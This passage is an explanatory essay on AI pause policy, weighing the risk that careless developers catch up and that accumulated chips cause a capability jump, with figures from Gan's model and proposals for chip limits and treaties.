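Some opponents of a pause argue that it would make a catastrophe more likely. If only careful developers stopped, careless ones would gain on them. And if chips kept accumulating during the pause, developers could make a sudden jump in capability when it ended.

Gan's calculations partly support the worry about careless developers. In his scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if the leader and the follower both race. A law that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk gets too high raises the total risk to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late, when both countries' systems are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up.

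A one-sided pause works much better in the same scenario. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the risk falls to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent for a joint pause. But the leader can't pause for longer without being overtaken. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the final stage, perhaps because it uses its AI to protect the world. Under that assumption, a 24-month joint pause reduces the risk to 7 percent, but if the follower's AI stays dangerous until it too reaches the final stage, the risk is 79 percent.

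The objection is strongest against a pause by one company, because its rivals could continue. A law could bind every company in a country, and a treaty could discourage other countries from staying out by restricting trade with them, as the Montreal Protocol did. Countries that control the chip supply could refuse to sell chips to those outside an AI agreement, although China is developing its own chips.

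One worry about pausing AI is that capabilities would jump suddenly when the pause ended. The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is a precedent, because the Soviet Union secretly prepared its next tests while it lasted. If computing power doubled every six months during a two-year AI pause, developers would end with 16 times as much as they started with. They could then skip several generations of models, and people would lose the chance to learn from each one.

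Supporters of a pause can reply that researchers would use the time to make AI safer, and that companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train new models. But companies might keep buying chips to serve existing customers, and safety research might make little progress without newer models to study, which is the objection Dario Amodei raises to a pause in 2023.

Gan's model can't show how dangerous a jump would be. It treats a given gain in capability as equally risky at any speed, except that slower progress leaves more time both for safety research and for accidents. People who fear a jump think speed itself adds danger, because there would be no intermediate systems to test safeguards on.

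Governments could reduce that danger by limiting new chips during a pause, or by raising the permitted amount of training gradually afterwards, much as Koh and Sanguanmoo propose. Governments would have to agree on those limits before the pause began.
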